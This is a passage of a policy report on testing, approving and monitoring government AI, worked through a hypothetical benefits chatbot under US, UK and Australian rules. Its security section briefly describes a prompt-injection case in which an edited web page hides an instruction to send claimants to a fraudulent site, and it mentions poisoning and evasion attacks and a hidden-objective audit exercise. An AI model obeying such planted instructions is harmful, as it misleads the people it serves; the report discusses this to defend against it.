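| High | Public chatbot; fraud-prediction model | All of the above, red teaming where the strategy requires it, and a limited pilot | Reviewer has full access and runs new tests | Head of the service, after the governance board has seen the evidence |

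The top tier should contain every system that meets OMB's definition. The middle tier deals with the problem Anex-Ries raised, that a system can affect a decision without being the principal basis for it. For example, a summary of case notes that omits a claimant's disability can lead an official to the wrong decision.

### What a high-impact system must have

OMB requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and consider feedback from users and the public. They had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had followed these practices. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

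Under the rule on testing, agencies must develop tests and risk-reduction plans that reflect the real-world outcomes they expect, and they must identify the expected benefits. An agency without access to the model, its code or its data must use another method, such as sending questions to the service and observing the answers, or giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results.

The benefits agency rents its language model, so it would have to use one of these methods. It is usually better for the agency to send the test questions itself, because a supplier that holds them could train the model on them and make later scores meaningless. OMB separately recommends that agencies check for this kind of training.

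The impact assessment brings the case for the system together in one document. It must contain at least:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and its suitability for the purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with any planned remedies
- a schedule for reassessment, including after significant modifications
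- costs and expected savings
- comments from an independent reviewer
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

Surprisingly, the list does not include the test results. The reviewer must work for the agency, must not have helped to develop the system, and must identify concerns or gaps in the assessment. An agency could apparently meet these requirements with a reviewer who never sees how the system performed. Under M-24-10, the reviewer had to examine the results of real-world tests as well as the assessment. An agency can restore that requirement by adding a sentence to its strategy.

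| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that affects safety or rights, in two categories | High-impact AI, in one category |
| Tests before launch | In conditions as close as possible to real use; no use unless the results show that the AI will deliver its benefits and that the agency can control the risks | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes; no stated standard for the results |
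| Independent review | Impact assessment and test results | Impact assessment |
| Review after launch | At least yearly and after significant modifications, with new real-world tests | Periodic, at intervals the agency sets, with reassessment after significant modifications |
| Discrimination | For AI that affects rights, measure differences in performance between demographic groups | Document possible effects on civil rights and any planned remedies |
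| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing | Exempt from the minimum practices, with conditions |

The pilot exemption is useful because some faults appear only when real claimants use the chatbot. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and record it centrally. Where possible, the agency must let people join or leave the pilot and give them enough notice to make an informed choice. It must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

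M-25-21 gives no figures for "limited scale and duration", so an agency that never formally ended a pilot might avoid the full requirements for years. The benefits agency's strategy could limit pilots to 500 claimants and eight weeks, with a new certificate for any extension. Claimants who volunteer to try a chatbot are also probably more confident online than those who refuse, so the pilot may make the service look easier to use than it is.

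A waiver exempts a particular system from one or more of the minimum practices. The chief AI officer can grant one only after a written, system-specific assessment finds that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. For example, after a flood, an agency might want to automatically translate thousands of people's applications for emergency payments. Waiting for a full impact assessment might leave families without money, so the chief AI officer might waive the assessment but keep the requirement to test the translations.

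OMB does not let the chief AI officer delegate decisions on waivers. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with the reasons. These rules are tighter than those for deciding that a system is not high-impact. An official who wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has an incentive to dispute the classification instead of asking for a waiver.

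### Approving the launch

OMB wants trained officials in American agencies to accept the risk of a system "at the lowest appropriate level", and it encourages agencies to choose those who answer for the results of the service. The official who accepts the risk is often someone other than the chief AI officer, and for the chatbot would probably be the head of the claims service. The chief AI officer sets up the process teams use to classify systems, arranges for independent review and keeps a central record of high-impact uses.

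Large agencies must also have an AI governance board. A deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The members include people responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights. The board coordinates and governs AI use, but OMB does not require it to approve individual systems. An agency that wants the board to approve its riskiest launches has to write this into its own strategy. Approval under these rules does not replace the separate security authorisation that federal information systems need.

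This arrangement creates conflicts of interest. The head of the claims service formally accepts the chatbot's risks but also wants shorter telephone queues. The chief AI officer oversees compliance and can waive the rules, but must also promote AI. In April 2025, the White House described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The independent reviewer provides a check but has no veto. The person accepting the risk must receive the reviewer's comments but need not act on them. Requiring that person to answer each serious comment in writing would make warnings harder to ignore.

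In Britain, a senior responsible owner (the official who answers for a project's success) and governance boards decide whether a system goes live. Under *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the testers recommend one of three outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, or rework specified parts first. Their report covers how much of the system they tested, the results for each quality attribute, trial users' views, and defects sorted by severity. If the team cannot fix a safety or ethical problem, those who approve the launch must accept it explicitly.

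A recommendation for the benefits chatbot might contain the following:

- Version: release 1.4, with rule pages dated 2 March.
- Coverage: all 12 benefits, in English only.
- Accuracy: 460 of 500 answers correct, against a pass mark of 450.
- Weakest area: 31 of 50 answers correct on benefits for carers, against a pass mark of 45.
- User trial: 27 of 30 claimants could explain what to do next.
- Defects: none critical and three serious, each with an owner and a date for repair.
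- Recommendation: proceed with conditions. The chatbot must pass questions about carers' benefits to staff until it reaches the pass mark. No more than 500 claimants may use it, and testers must report again in six weeks.

The chatbot passes overall but fails for carers, so a report that gave only the overall result would have supported an unrestricted launch. Each condition of the launch also needs someone to check it, since the project team may move on to other work afterwards. The agency then keeps a record of the approval, such as a signed form or meeting minutes, so that if the chatbot later misleads claimants, investigators can see what the senior responsible owner knew at the time.

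### Should testers be separate from developers?

Both American memoranda require a reviewer who did not help to develop the system. An independent reviewer is useful because developers tend to test for the problems they had in mind when they built the system. If the chatbot's team assumed that claimants would ask about one benefit at a time, it will probably write test questions that each cover only one benefit. Developers also have deadlines to meet and reputations to protect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, describes a workshop participant asking how far anyone can trust internal compliance checks when failures to comply are so common.

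Separation can also cause delay. Another participant in the same research described waiting months for permission to run studies, including studies exempt from the rules on human subjects. During a four-week review of the chatbot, claimants must take 40,000 questions elsewhere, mostly to a busy telephone line. The review can still be worthwhile. If it finds a fault that would mislead carers 200 times a week, and complaints would have taken ten weeks to reveal it, the review prevents 2,000 wrong answers. The same delay would be hard to justify for a tool that sorts the agency's post.

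A more serious objection is that outsiders may not know which shortcuts the developers took or which data they distrusted. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. One exercise with an unusual task can't show how much access matters in routine testing, but it suggests that an independent tester who sees only the finished product may miss faults that an insider could find.

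These arguments support having a reviewer who did not develop the system judge it, using information shared by the developers. The chatbot's developers should run their own tests first, because they can find and repair ordinary faults most quickly. The reviewer should then have access to their code, records and list of known weaknesses, and write some new questions that the developers never see. The developers can correct factual errors in the reviewer's report but should not be able to change its conclusions. If the supplier refuses to share information about the model, the reviewer should state which checks this prevented.

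Small agencies may find even this difficult if only one person there understands the system. They could exchange reviewers with another agency, although M-25-21 would still require someone inside the agency to review the impact assessment. OMB's older rule was also stricter about reviews after launch. It required oversight of those reviews by an authority that neither developed nor operated the system. The current definition of a reviewer excludes only people who helped develop the system, so the manager who runs the chatbot every day could review it, despite having an interest in keeping it running.

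### Monitoring the live system

OMB requires agencies to test high-impact systems after launch and have people review them periodically, where feasible. This monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or the way people use it. OMB doesn't specify what agencies should measure or how often.

NIST's AI centre tried to establish what good monitoring involves. For their report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research, and they reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the subjects of monitoring into six categories, which the benefits agency could apply to its chatbot as follows:

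- Functionality: the share of sampled answers that experts mark as correct.
- Operations: response times, outages and running costs.
- Human factors: whether claimants understand the answers and know when to ask a person.
- Security: attempts to extract private data or make the chatbot ignore its instructions.
- Compliance: whether the service still meets data protection and accessibility rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether fewer eligible people apply for a benefit after the chatbot opens.

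The report collects expert opinion and does not measure which methods work. Its main finding is that the field lacks trusted standards for monitoring, including agreed measures and thresholds for action. Workshop participants raised more problems with human factors than with any other category, and these problems took up a larger share of their discussion than of the published research. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, and this gap is worrying for a benefits agency.

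Another problem is that nobody has written approved answers to the 10,000 questions that arrive each week, as the testers did for the test questions before launch. An expert could mark a random sample of 100 answers in about three hours and 20 minutes, at two minutes each. That would probably reveal a large fall in accuracy, but the sample might include no questions about a rarely claimed benefit, so the agency could take extra samples from small or vulnerable groups.

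Feedback from users is cheaper but less representative. Workshop participants warned that most people ignore automatic surveys and that unhappy users are more likely to respond. Claimants also can't report an error they don't recognise. A separate memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to give their own users of language models a way to report outputs that break OMB's principles on unbiased AI. Staff could also use a reporting button to flag ordinary faults, such as wrong payment rates.

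Monitoring can intrude on privacy, because claimants may mention illness, debts or family disputes in their questions. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity can help identify people even when a record contains no name. The agency has to decide who may read the logs and how long to keep them, while keeping enough to trace a fault. If the website, the search tool and the supplier keep separate records, staff also need a shared reference number to reconstruct what happened to one question.

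The workshops did not settle who should monitor a system, how often, or what should trigger a new evaluation. An agency cannot wait for agreement on these points, so for each measure its strategy should name a person, set a threshold and state what that person must do when a result crosses it.

### A drift calculation for the chatbot

Thresholds are commonly set for drift in the inputs. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* suggests measuring the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data. The benefits agency can't calculate this because the supplier holds the training data, but it can compare recent questions with those it received during the pilot.

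Suppose that 50 per cent of the pilot questions were about payments, 30 per cent about eligibility and 20 per cent about changes in circumstances, such as a new job or partner. Six months later the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The population stability index, a measure long used in credit scoring, combines these changes into one number:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

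Here, Σ means adding the results for all the types, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Question type | Old share | New share | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) | 0.022 |
| Eligibility | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 × ln(1) | 0 |
| Changes in circumstances | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.063 |

The total is below the usual alert level of 0.1, so the monitoring software would raise no alarm. If more payment questions were replaced by questions about changes in circumstances, the index would pass 0.1 only when questions about changes in circumstances reached about 33 per cent of the total number of questions.

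Yet the service may already have become noticeably worse. Suppose the chatbot answers 98 per cent of payment questions correctly, 95 per cent of eligibility questions and 80 per cent of questions about changes in circumstances. It gave 650 wrong answers a week with the old mix and gives 830 with the new one, an increase of more than a quarter, although its accuracy on each type of question is unchanged. The index cannot detect this because it does not measure how difficult or important the questions are. It would also be 0.063 if the mix moved back from 40/30/30 to 50/30/20, even though the service would be improving.

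The index also misses any change that doesn't alter the shares. If the government raises payment rates in April and the rule pages are out of date, the chatbot may answer thousands of payment questions wrongly while the index stays at zero. The same could happen if the supplier changed the language model. The index could also miss unfamiliar questions about a new benefit if the software counts them under "eligibility". The total number of questions could double without changing the index.

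Grouping questions into three broad types will hide changes that thirty narrower types would reveal, but narrow types contain few questions, so their shares vary by chance from week to week. The agency should therefore use the index as one prompt for investigation among others. It could also estimate weekly errors by multiplying the number of questions of each type by the latest error rate for that type and adding the results. In this example, an alert at 750 estimated errors a week would have caught the change.

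### Which changes call for new tests

A drift alert is only one reason to test again. OMB requires agencies to plan to reassess a system after a "significant modification", which means a change to the system, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. Because the definition depends on the consequences of a change rather than the amount of code involved, a one-line edit to the chatbot's instructions could qualify, while a complete redesign of the web page might not.

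This creates a practical difficulty, because the team may not know whether a change has made the old results misleading until it has repeated some tests. The British framework avoids the problem by asking teams to retest whenever they change the data, the model or the process that connects them. Its examples of good practice include repeating the whole set of tests after each monthly update and holding an annual audit. For major changes, the benefits agency could follow the British rule in full. It could start with a smaller set of regression tests for minor ones:

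| Change | Tests to repeat | Who decides whether the service continues |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier replaces or updates the language model | Full test plan, including red teaming | Head of the service, after independent review |
| Staff edit the standing instructions | All regression tests; full plan if results fall | System owner |
| Payment rates change | Every question about rates, and a check that old pages have gone | System owner |
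| Government introduces a new benefit | New questions from benefits experts, and all regression tests | System owner |
| Agency opens the service to a new group, such as employers | New risk classification, then a revised test plan | Head of the service |
| Monitoring crosses a threshold | Expert marking of recent answers, then tests of the likely cause | System owner |
| No known change for three months | All regression tests and a sample of recent questions | System owner |

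The last row guards against unannounced changes. It also replaces M-24-10's requirement to repeat real-world testing at least once a year, which the US government has removed. Risk scores need updating as well as test results. The UK Government suggests that teams consider reassessing risks after early public trials and when the underlying model is updated.

### Rolling back and shutting down

When a retest fails, the agency needs a way to return to the last version that passed. For the chatbot, this means keeping the old instructions, search settings and rule pages together, and checking that they still work. The supplier of the rented model may have withdrawn the earlier version, in which case the agency can't roll back fully and may have to close the service or limit it to questions it still answers reliably. A contract requiring the supplier to keep the old model available for three months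 after an update would reduce this risk.

Under M-25-21, agencies must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs inadequately until they have fixed it, and must end its use if they can't properly reduce the risk. A shutdown plan should name people who can act outside office hours. At 10,000 questions a week, the chatbot answers about 60 an hour on average. If a fault appears at six on a Friday evening and nobody can close the service until nine on Monday morning, it will answer about 3,750 more questions. If a duty officer can close it within 40 minutes, it will answer about 40.

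Rolling back or shutting down a system does not correct the answers that claimants have already received. The agency needs to use its logs, where the law allows, to identify who may have relied on a wrong answer, and publish a correction for anyone it cannot identify. An AI agent that updates claimants' records would also need a way to reverse each change. The *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* framework measures reversals as the percentage of AI decisions that people overturn. A high percentage may indicate poor decisions or a lack of trust.

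Staff must also be able to take over the work. The framework warns that people may lose skills when AI does a task for them, which makes them less able to check the system or replace it. If the benefits agency closes its telephone line because the chatbot handles most questions, it may have nobody left who can explain the rules when the chatbot fails. The agency could keep a small team answering calls every week and practise a full shutdown of the chatbot once or twice a year, recording how long claimants wait for help.

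## What does each discipline test?

A claimant benefits from the chatbot only if she describes her circumstances properly, the chatbot answers correctly, and she understands the answer and acts on it. Suppose that 80 per cent of claimants give the necessary facts, the chatbot answers 95 per cent of them correctly, 85 per cent of those people understand the answer, and 90 per cent of those act on it. Then only about 58 per cent of claimants take the right step (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90). Raising the chatbot's accuracy to 99 per cent would lift the total to about 61 per cent. If better prompts on the website instead led 90 per cent of claimants to give the necessary facts, the total would rise to about 65 per cent, but testers who checked only the model's answers would not discover this.

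The Department of Defense therefore considers capability tests alone insufficient for AI. CNAS (2025), an American security policy think tank, warned that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. These four steps also do not cover every failure. An accurate, clear chatbot can still break data protection law or be inaccessible to blind claimants.

Few people have the skills to look for all of these faults. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* divides the work among data scientists, test engineers, legal and ethics advisers, and security and operational teams. An agency that built its test team only from the paper's list of main roles would lack statisticians, human-factors specialists and caseworkers.

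### Data science, test engineering and statistics

Data scientists test whether a model has learned patterns that hold for new cases. They examine the training data and compare the model's scores on training examples with its scores on new ones. In the British framework's example, a score of 99 per cent on training examples and 85 per cent on new ones is a warning that the model has memorised its training data. They give the test team a description of the data and its gaps, and a count of each type of error.

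Only they are likely to catch leakage, in which the training data contains the answer. The agency's fraud model might learn from a field that investigators fill in only after confirming a fraud. It would score very well on old cases, including those held back from training, but fail on new claims, where the field is empty.

Test engineers check whether the whole service works, including when something goes wrong. Their methods include fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreements as possible faults. For the chatbot, they might also disconnect the search tool mid-question. If the language model then answers from its training and gives two-year-old payment rates without warning, they have found a fault that is hidden while the search tool works. They hand over a log of test cases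 and a list of defects, with steps to reproduce each one.

Statisticians assess how far a result on a sample supports a claim about the live service. They design the sample, choose its size, and report the margin of error and the kinds of case the result covers. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing suggests checking whether the test data contains the same combinations of features as real use. For example, a set of 500 questions could include many about carers and many about part-time workers but none about carers who work part-time. The set would then miss cases where two benefit rules interact, even though each question looked sound on its own.

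### Security

Security testers look for what someone could deliberately make the system do. They test the connections between components, check who can log in, and try to extract private data. They sometimes work in a red team with other specialists. The Department of Defense requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include data poisoning, extraction and evasion attacks. Evasion means deceiving a system so that it gives wrong results.

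The chatbot reads web pages, so an attacker who could edit one might hide an instruction there telling the model to send claimants to a fraudulent site. The chatbot could still answer all 500 ordinary questions correctly if none brought up that page. The security testers' evidence is a set of findings, each rated for severity, that the engineers can use to repeat each attack after a repair.

### Subject experts, law and ethics, accessibility, and operations

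Caseworkers, or clinicians in a health service, judge whether an answer is right for the person who asked. They write realistic cases, agree the correct answers and mark the system's answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues split this work between two groups. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A benefits agency could do the same with caseworkers, so that the correct answers do not depend on one person's reading of the rules. An experienced caseworker would also notice when an answer matches the rule page but omits a deadline that claimants often miss.

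Lawyers decide whether the agency may lawfully use the system as planned, and ethics advisers decide whether it should. They check the test results and the use of data against equality and data protection law. They also add ethical risks to the test plan, such as a system unfairly denying someone a service. If the agency trained its fraud model on chatbot logs in which claimants mention their illnesses, data scientists might see only an improvement in accuracy, while a lawyer would ask what legal basis the agency had for using the logs. The lawyers provide a written opinion, with any conditions on use.

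Accessibility specialists test whether disabled people can use the service. They check it against the web accessibility guidelines, operate it by keyboard and screen reader, and watch disabled people try it. If the chatbot displays its answer one word at a time, a screen reader may keep rereading it from the beginning, which a sighted tester would not notice. The British framework warns that some AI systems require fluent reading and writing, which excludes people with dyslexia or learning disabilities. The specialists report each barrier and the people it affects.

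Operational staff judge whether the agency can run the service in difficult conditions as well as normal ones. They work trial shifts, rehearse faults and record the time and people needed. If the chatbot passes 8 per cent of its 10,000 weekly questions to the telephone team, and each call takes 12 minutes, the team has 160 extra hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. Even if the chatbot is right to pass on all those questions, the service would fail if nobody could answer them.

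### Human factors

Human-factors specialists study how people understand, use and depend on a system. Suppose the agency's telephone staff also use the chatbot. It drafts an answer while the claimant waits, and the staff member decides whether to read it out. The agency then has to test the staff and the chatbot together.

CDAO's human-systems framework, which the Department of Defense summarises, contains 13 concepts for such tests, grouped by the stages of US Air Force officer John Boyd's decision cycle: observe, orient, decide and act. CDAO wrote the framework for soldiers, but the concepts apply to telephone staff with little change.

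| Stage | Concept | What testers would examine in the telephone tool |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Whether staff can predict what the tool will do |
| | Boundary awareness | Whether staff know its limits |
| | Situational awareness | Whether staff keep track of the claimant's case |
| | Information quality: objectivity | Whether drafts are as accurate and certain as staff need |
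| | Information quality: utility | Whether drafts help staff to complete calls |
| | Information quality: interpretability | Whether staff understand drafts during a rush |
| | Explainable AI | Whether explanations improve decisions and results |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Whether trust matches the tool's performance |
| | Emergence | What unexpected behaviour appears when staff, claimants and tool interact freely |
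| | Workload | How much effort staff need on normal and abnormal days |
| Act | Function allocation | Which tasks belong to staff and which to the tool |
| | Usability | Whether each screen, and the service as a whole, is easy to use |
| | Training quality | Whether training prepares ordinary staff, not just engineers or hand-picked crews |

CDAO lists behavioural tests, surveys and interviews for most of these concepts, although several still need new survey scales. It advises testers to measure situational awareness with more than people's own reports, but not to promise such measurements unless they have the resources to make them. One common method is to pause a simulated call, hide the screen and ask the staff member what the claimant has said about her savings.

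Testers can measure a staff member's mental model of a tool by asking her to predict how it will perform. They show her 20 questions and ask whether the tool will answer each one correctly, answer it wrongly or decline. They then run the questions through the tool and count her correct predictions. An interview can reveal why her other predictions were wrong. For example, she may believe that the tool reads the claimant's file when it receives only the question.

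Testing boundary awareness requires questions near or beyond the tool's limits. If the chatbot is right on only 31 of 50 questions about carers' benefits, a person who knows its limits will doubt its drafts on that subject and look up the rules. Someone who expects a correct draft every time has poor boundary awareness, even if she predicts its performance on easy questions perfectly. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) adds a questionnaire on how predictable people find a system. People who find a system predictable may still predict it badly, so testers should use such a questionnaire alongside the prediction test.

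Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. To measure this, testers need a mixture of correct and wrong drafts. For example, 20 staff could each see 50 drafts, 40 correct and 10 wrong, before and after a short training course.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts accepted, out of 800 | 760 (95%) | 720 (90%) |
| Wrong drafts accepted, out of 200 | 150 (75%) | 60 (30%) |
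| Right decisions, out of 1,000 | 810 | 860 |

Accepting every draft unread would produce 800 right decisions, so before training, staff's checks add only ten. After training, staff accept fewer drafts and make better decisions. A survey that measured only their trust in the tool might record this improvement as a loss of trust. CDAO also wants testers to measure trust under different operating conditions. If staff accept drafts about carers as readily as drafts about payment rates, their trust is not following the tool's accuracy.

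Over-trust in AI can severely impair people's judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI tool read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. An agency has to repeat the trust test when it improves its model, because staff may check the output less.

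Testers commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They can also measure behaviour, such as the time per call and the share of drafts that staff check against the rules. CDAO wants measurements under normal and abnormal conditions, within safe limits. The agency could use actors as callers, double the queue and then switch off the tool. Staff who check 80 per cent of drafts on a quiet afternoon might check 25 per cent in a rush, so testing trust only on the quiet afternoon would give results that are too optimistic.

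Too little work can also be a problem. CDAO warns that people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, and it recommends evaluating the users as well as the system after launch.

The Department of Defense requires part of this in operational testing. Its manual requires evaluators to examine how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it performs outside its expected range, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, but these measures would work for the telephone tool.

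### Explanations and emergence

CDAO found no ready-made measures for explainable AI or emergence, and the Department of Defense repeated this finding in its February 2025 guidebook. The gap has since narrowed, but some measures are still missing.

Researchers have mostly developed questionnaires to test explanations. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) covers only how well people understand the data fields that an explanation mentions. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, validated an Italian version of a 2020 scale. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), people rated eight statements, including one that the explanations let them judge when to trust the model.

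All three rely on self-reports, whereas CDAO wants testers to measure how explanations affect decisions and the success of the work. The agency would have to build that test itself, which it could do by showing explanations to a random half of the telephone staff and comparing how often each half accepted correct and wrong drafts. A persuasive explanation could score well on a questionnaire yet lead staff to accept more wrong drafts.

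Emergence has a more promising candidate. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a test of whether a group of AI agents behaves as more than a collection of individuals. In an experiment that Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One of the tests uses this score:

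Ψ = I(group now; group later) − Σ I(each agent now; group later)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Σ sums the results for all the agents. Suppose the group's current error provides 0.9 bits of information about its later error, and each of the ten agents provides 0.05 bits. The score is 0.9 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.4. A positive score indicates that the group's behaviour carries information beyond its separate parts. Riedl found scores significantly above zero.

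The score can miss real emergence when agents provide much of the same information. If each agent provided 0.1 bits, for example, the score would be 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. The result also depends on what testers count as a part, which outcome they choose and how far ahead they look. A positive score doesn't show whether the behaviour is harmful. Riedl and Rosas provide code, so a team testing several agents that update claimants' records could try the method. For telephone staff and a chatbot, it is more practical to follow CDAO's advice, which is to pay for sessions of free use, watch for surprises and investigate each one.

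### How people and AI perform together

Bean and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest evidence that a model's score does not predict how people will perform with it. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either one of three language models or whatever help they would normally use at home. Each participant read a medical scenario written by doctors, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

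| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model did significantly better than people with one at naming conditions, and about as well at choosing an action. The failure had at least two causes. Users often left out important symptoms, and their first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer.

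The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how people performed with them. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, the models did better than they had with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. A benefits agency therefore can't rely on simulated claimants to replace a user trial. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing facts, so the size of the gap between these tests and real use is less certain today than its existence.

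A broader and more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a similar gap on average. It combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because results varied widely between studies and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human checks.

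Combinations of people and AI can also succeed. Riedl and Rosas discuss a study in which people improved with AI help even on questions the AI could not solve alone. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), on access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, but they warn that this comparison does not establish cause.

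How people and AI divide the work can affect a system's results. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield and varied who classified each road, who chose the route and who could override whom. These changes significantly altered the results, even though the AI's technical performance stayed constant. The simulated people followed fixed rules, so the study cannot identify the best arrangement for a real team.

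The agency should therefore test the telephone service with staff alone, with the tool alone, and with both together. Without testing the tool alone, it might conclude that staff improve the tool's results when they make them worse.

### Joining the evidence

Nine disciplines working separately would produce nine reports that a busy official might never connect. A shared risk register brings them together by listing each possible harm once, with the evidence from every discipline beside it. One entry for the public chatbot might be that a carer does not claim because the chatbot wrongly tells her she is ineligible:

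- Caseworkers mark 19 of 50 answers about carers' benefits as wrong, or 38 per cent.
- Operational records show that 300 carers ask such questions each week, so about 114 receive a wrong answer.
- In a human-factors trial, 80 per cent of people believe a wrong answer, which leaves about 91 carers.
- Call records suggest that a quarter of these would telephone anyway, which leaves about 68.

The estimate of 68 carers a week required more than one discipline. It is rough, because people in a trial may behave differently from real claimants, but it lets the official weigh one estimate of harm instead of four separate figures.

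Someone has to keep the register and make sure the specialists talk to one another. For operational testing, the Department of Defense requires a single integrated test team, which must include experts in AI, learning models and data and must record unexpected behaviour. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) advised the US Air Force to appoint a champion for AI testing who has experience in both AI and testing, and to set out formally who reports to whom. The benefits agency could name one test lead for the chatbot and one for each discipline. In a small agency, one person might hold several of these roles.

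The team also needs a rule for evidence that conflicts. Suppose the telephone tool drafts 96 per cent of answers correctly, but staff accept three-quarters of the wrong ones. A scorecard that averaged accuracy and trust might produce a comfortable pass. The agency could instead adopt this rule:

1. Each quality attribute has its own pass mark, and a high score on one cannot make up for a failure on another.
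2. When two tests disagree about the same outcome, the test closer to real use counts for more, unless it is too small to be reliable.
3. The team finds the cause of the disagreement and tests again before anyone widens the release.

Under this rule, the tool passes on accuracy and fails on trust. Because staff catch so few errors, the agency can't count their checks as an effective safeguard. The agency could change the tool, for example by showing the relevant rule beside each draft and withholding drafts on carers' benefits, and then repeat the trust test. Or it could accept that the tool is in effect answering claimants alone and require it to meet the standard for a system that nobody checks.

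A reasonable objection is that having many reviewers diffuses responsibility, because each may assume that somebody else has checked. If four reviewers each catch half of all faults independently, only about 6 per cent escape (0.5⁴). If each relaxes because of the other three and catches only 30 per cent, about 24 per cent escape (0.7⁴), compared with 20 per cent for one careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent.

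That calculation assumes that all four look for the same faults, but the disciplines mostly look for different ones. Removing the accessibility specialist would not make the lawyer more likely to notice a problem with screen readers. The danger is greatest with faults that could fall to more than one discipline. If the search tool fetches an old rule page, data scientists may consider it an engineering fault, while engineers may think caseworkers should have updated the page.

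The agency can reduce this danger by giving every entry in the register one owner and asking specialists to report their evidence and unresolved doubts rather than sign off jointly. One official then makes the decision and is accountable for it. A low-risk tool rarely needs nine reviewers. For software that sorts the post, one tester who knows when to call a specialist is probably enough.

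## How many tests are enough, and what do the results show?

The official who decides whether to release the benefits chatbot will probably look first at the score in the test report, which shows 460 of 500 answers correct against a pass mark of 450. Another 500 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score, and the same 500 might have done so on another day. The official therefore needs to know how much the score could have varied by chance, and the testers need to set the pass mark before they start.

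Australia's technical standard deals with these decisions in criteria 91 to 94, which cover bias, pass criteria, coverage and the adequacy of the tests.

### Setting a pass mark when answers vary

A test of the agency's savings calculator has one correct output, so one run is enough to tell whether it passes. When a system's outputs vary, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests in criterion 92 repeating the test and setting thresholds, minimum values or averages, but it gives no figures.

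Suppose the chatbot passes on a question if it answers correctly in at least nine of ten runs. If its true accuracy on that question is 95 per cent, it will pass about 91 per cent of the time, but at 80 per cent accuracy it will still pass about 38 per cent of the time, even though it gives one claimant in five a wrong answer. With 30 runs and a threshold of 27, a chatbot with 80 per cent accuracy will pass only about 12 per cent of the time. The agency might reserve 30 runs for questions where a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home.

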